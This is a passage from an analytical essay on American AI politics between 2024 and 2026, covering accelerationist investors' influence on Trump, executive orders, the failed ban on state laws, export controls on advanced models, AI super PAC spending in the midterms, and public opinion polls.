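Andreessen and Horowitz announced in July 2024 that they were supporting Trump, and explained why on their podcast, which Masnick (2026) quotes in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. They had recently spent three hours at dinner with Trump at his New Jersey golf club, where they "confirmed" his promise to repeal Biden's order. Horowitz recalled Trump telling them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because a world in which China won would be very bad. Horowitz thought this simple view was more accurate than the complicated one he had heard from Biden's staff.

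Horowitz also attacked precaution, the target of the manifesto's fifth premise. He compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour. The comparison is unfair to Biden's order, which didn't outlaw any model. The order was closer to making carmakers report their crash tests.

Masnick, who is hostile to both men, thinks they mainly wanted access to power. They complained at length that Biden would not meet them and that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who was suing cryptocurrency companies, had ignored at least half a dozen requests. Access clearly mattered to them, but they also had real disagreements with Biden about AI and cryptocurrency.

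The reason Trump himself gave them, that America must not lose to China, mattered more in the end. He hadn't told them that AI was safe. A president who finds AI frightening and wants to stay ahead of foreign rivals may remove rules that slow American companies, but he may also decide that a particular model is too dangerous to let rivals use.

### From Washington to Paris

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever hindered this policy. He also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

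Vice President JD Vance made the argument at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that people at such conferences tended to be "too risk-averse", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He used nearly all of Andreessen's economic premises. He said AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if regulation deterred people from taking risks. He also argued that restrictions would "unfairly benefit incumbents", which is the Little Tech argument. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle in favour of permissionless innovation. The institute employs Adam Thierer, who wrote a book on permissionless innovation.

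More than 60 countries signed a declaration at the Paris AI summit calling for AI to be open, ethical and safe. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). A vague pledge is easy to sign, so China's signature is very weak evidence of how careful it will be.

The action plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It recommended speeding up permits for data centres, supporting open models, and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But it also called for the government to test the most advanced models for national security risks and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI. Its main author, Dean Ball, took such risks more seriously than Vance's speech had suggested the administration would.

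### Ninety-nine to one

By then state laws were the main obstacle to accelerationist policy. Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but a president can't do so by executive order alone. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban so that states that ignored it would lose some federal broadband money.

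On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort after abandoning a compromise with Cruz. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she objected to overriding such laws before Congress had replaced them. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Still, the vote showed that many Republicans didn't accept the case against state rules when the alternative was no rules at all. A second attempt to pass the ban, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn.

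After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. He signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose part of their broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state laws but leave alone those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

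Trump gave three reasons for the order besides the race with America's adversaries. He said that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states try to regulate business beyond their borders. His example of ideological bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. By the time Andreessen's case reached the president, it was mostly about China and the burden of complying with state rules, and neither this order nor the one from January contains the manifesto's most dramatic claim, that slowing AI causes deaths.

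The argument about paperwork is the better one, but it fits awkwardly with Andreessen's use of Hayek. If nobody at the centre knows enough to steer technology, people should learn more from fifty states trying different rules than from one national rule. Accelerationists can answer that a company can't easily train a separate model for each state, so California's rules govern people in Ohio who never voted for them. That is a good answer for rules about how companies build models, but a weaker one for rules about how a local employer uses a model to choose between applicants.

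Andreessen Horowitz was unusually involved in federal AI policy. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reports that the firm offered lawmakers its own proposals a week after the order. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly called the firm before anyone else outside government when considering moves that could affect AI companies.

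In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September Congress seemed likely to pass only one AI measure before the elections, a weak one on electricity costs.

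### The government withdraws two models

The reversal began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected partners. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing powerful models much as the FDA approves drugs. Officials settled on a milder executive order, under which companies could volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release.

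Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony while executives were already travelling to it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had phoned him to object. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

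Other supporters of Trump wanted the opposite. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such powers, so its figure deserves some caution, but independent polls also found most Republicans worried about AI.

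On 2 June Trump signed a softer version, which cut the 90 days to 30. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Sacks praised the order for ruling out an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The title of a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis sums up the general impression: *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*.

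On 12 June, after Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury secretary, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls are rules about what companies may send abroad, but these also made Anthropic withdraw the models from American customers. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model to about 20 approved partners. On 26 June the administration restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 approved companies. Both models returned on 1 July, according to an October Lawfare article on what it calls a de facto licensing system.

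### How accelerationists responded

Accelerationists reacted in different ways. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a think tank friendly to the technology industry, called the supposedly voluntary programme an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that seldom agrees with the foundation, similarly called the programme "voluntary" in name only. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's worries were "100 percent legitimate" but that it was probably overreacting. According to Masnick, Andreessen and Horowitz, who had warned that Biden would hold back powerful models, had by the end of June said nothing about Trump doing so.

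Executives at the leading laboratories told Politico that the improvised controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed. But they were afraid to complain in case the government punished them with more controls. The industry had spent two years fighting regulation, but now their trade association asked for a formal process. The request makes sense, because a published rule at least lets a company find out what it has to do.

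Accelerationists can fairly cite the episode as support for their doubts about government. Officials stopped two products for 19 days, never properly explained why they held Fable 5 back longer than Mythos 5, and cut off some of their own agencies. Sacks had also predicted licensing in practice, although it came through export controls rather than the voluntary testing he had objected to.

But the absence of rules didn't prevent the delay, and may have made it worse. Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department under Biden, said officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they hadn't hired experts or prepared for them. If governments act anyway when a model frightens them, as they probably will, then opposing every rule in advance leaves officials to decide in a hurry with whatever powers they have.

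### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's statements on AI that autumn were mixed. On 14 September he called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the group commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity and biology and the risk of AI escaping human control, and began work on a system for reporting incidents. In early November Trump told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

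These remarks are more consistent than they seem, and they fit what Trump told Andreessen and Horowitz over dinner in 2024. He changed his mind about how much precaution the race allowed, but he never adopted the manifesto's view that precaution is immoral.

### Leading the Future and its rivals

Meanwhile accelerationists took their case to voters. Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025 with about $100 million in money and pledges, wants light regulation and one national law in place of state laws. As a super PAC, it may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

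The backers of Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had frightened many politicians in 2024 by spending tens of millions of dollars against critics of the industry. This time some donors had second thoughts. The Brockmans had been expected to give a second $25 million, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes Brockman telling OpenAI's staff in June that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. Another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said through an aide that he regretted giving. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September.

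Its opponents also had money from AI companies. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, although Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for elections. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to make it embarrassing for candidates to take AI companies' money. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts spending by the accelerationist side at $27.9 million and by its opponents at $44.4 million, although many people had expected the accelerationists to dominate election spending.

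The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. The campaign against him may have deterred other legislators, but it did little to advance Leading the Future's policy goals, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

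In the November elections Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future also backed Republicans in close House races in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost.

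### Why the results are hard to read

It is tempting to conclude that voters punished accelerationists. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives opposition to data centres some of the credit for Democratic victories. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of both chambers, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Counting the candidates Gage names, and leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, gives this result:

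| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

Twelve of these 13 candidates were either Democrats who won or Republicans who lost. The two networks backed opposing candidates in one Florida district, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat, who won. The candidates' views on AI may have made some difference, but these results can't show it.

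The perfect record of the two newer groups has the same explanation. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost. One candidate was on both groups' lists, and nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans.

Safe seats, by contrast, inflate a super PAC's win rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, which claimed to have backed winners in about 92 percent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A super PAC can raise its win rate as high as it likes by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Those donations can still buy gratitude, but the wins don't show that voters liked the super PAC's message.

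Leading the Future says that one election proves little, that it is committed for several elections, and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It has more than $20 million left. Sam Altman was less hopeful, saying in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. After the vote, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should pass legislation before 2028 to recover it.

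### Data centres and opinion polls

Local votes on data centres separate views on AI from party loyalty better than the congressional races do. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and went against the industry in 40 of them. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Some of these places vote heavily Republican, so the Democratic wave can't explain the result. But places where nobody minds a data centre probably don't hold a vote on one, and people who do mind are often thinking about noise or electricity bills. The votes are strong evidence that people object to how nearby data centres affect them, but they give little reason to think those people want AI laboratories to slow down.

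In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast. Only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly, which is the accelerationist view. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

Neither answer shows what people would give up for a slower pace, such as cheaper services or a new drug a year sooner. Majority support doesn't prove a policy right, either. Most Germans supported closing the country's nuclear reactors, and the closure was probably a mistake. But the polls make it hard to blame restraint on a small elite, as Andreessen did in the manifesto. Sacks at least accepts that the public is frightened, though he blames donors for frightening it.

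Accelerationists will therefore need to bargain for the national law they want. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, and that the patchwork of state laws will continue. Trump can veto whatever they pass, so a law that preempts state laws would need the support of both Trump, who opposes robust regulation, and the Democrats, who rejected preemption in June even when it came with audits.
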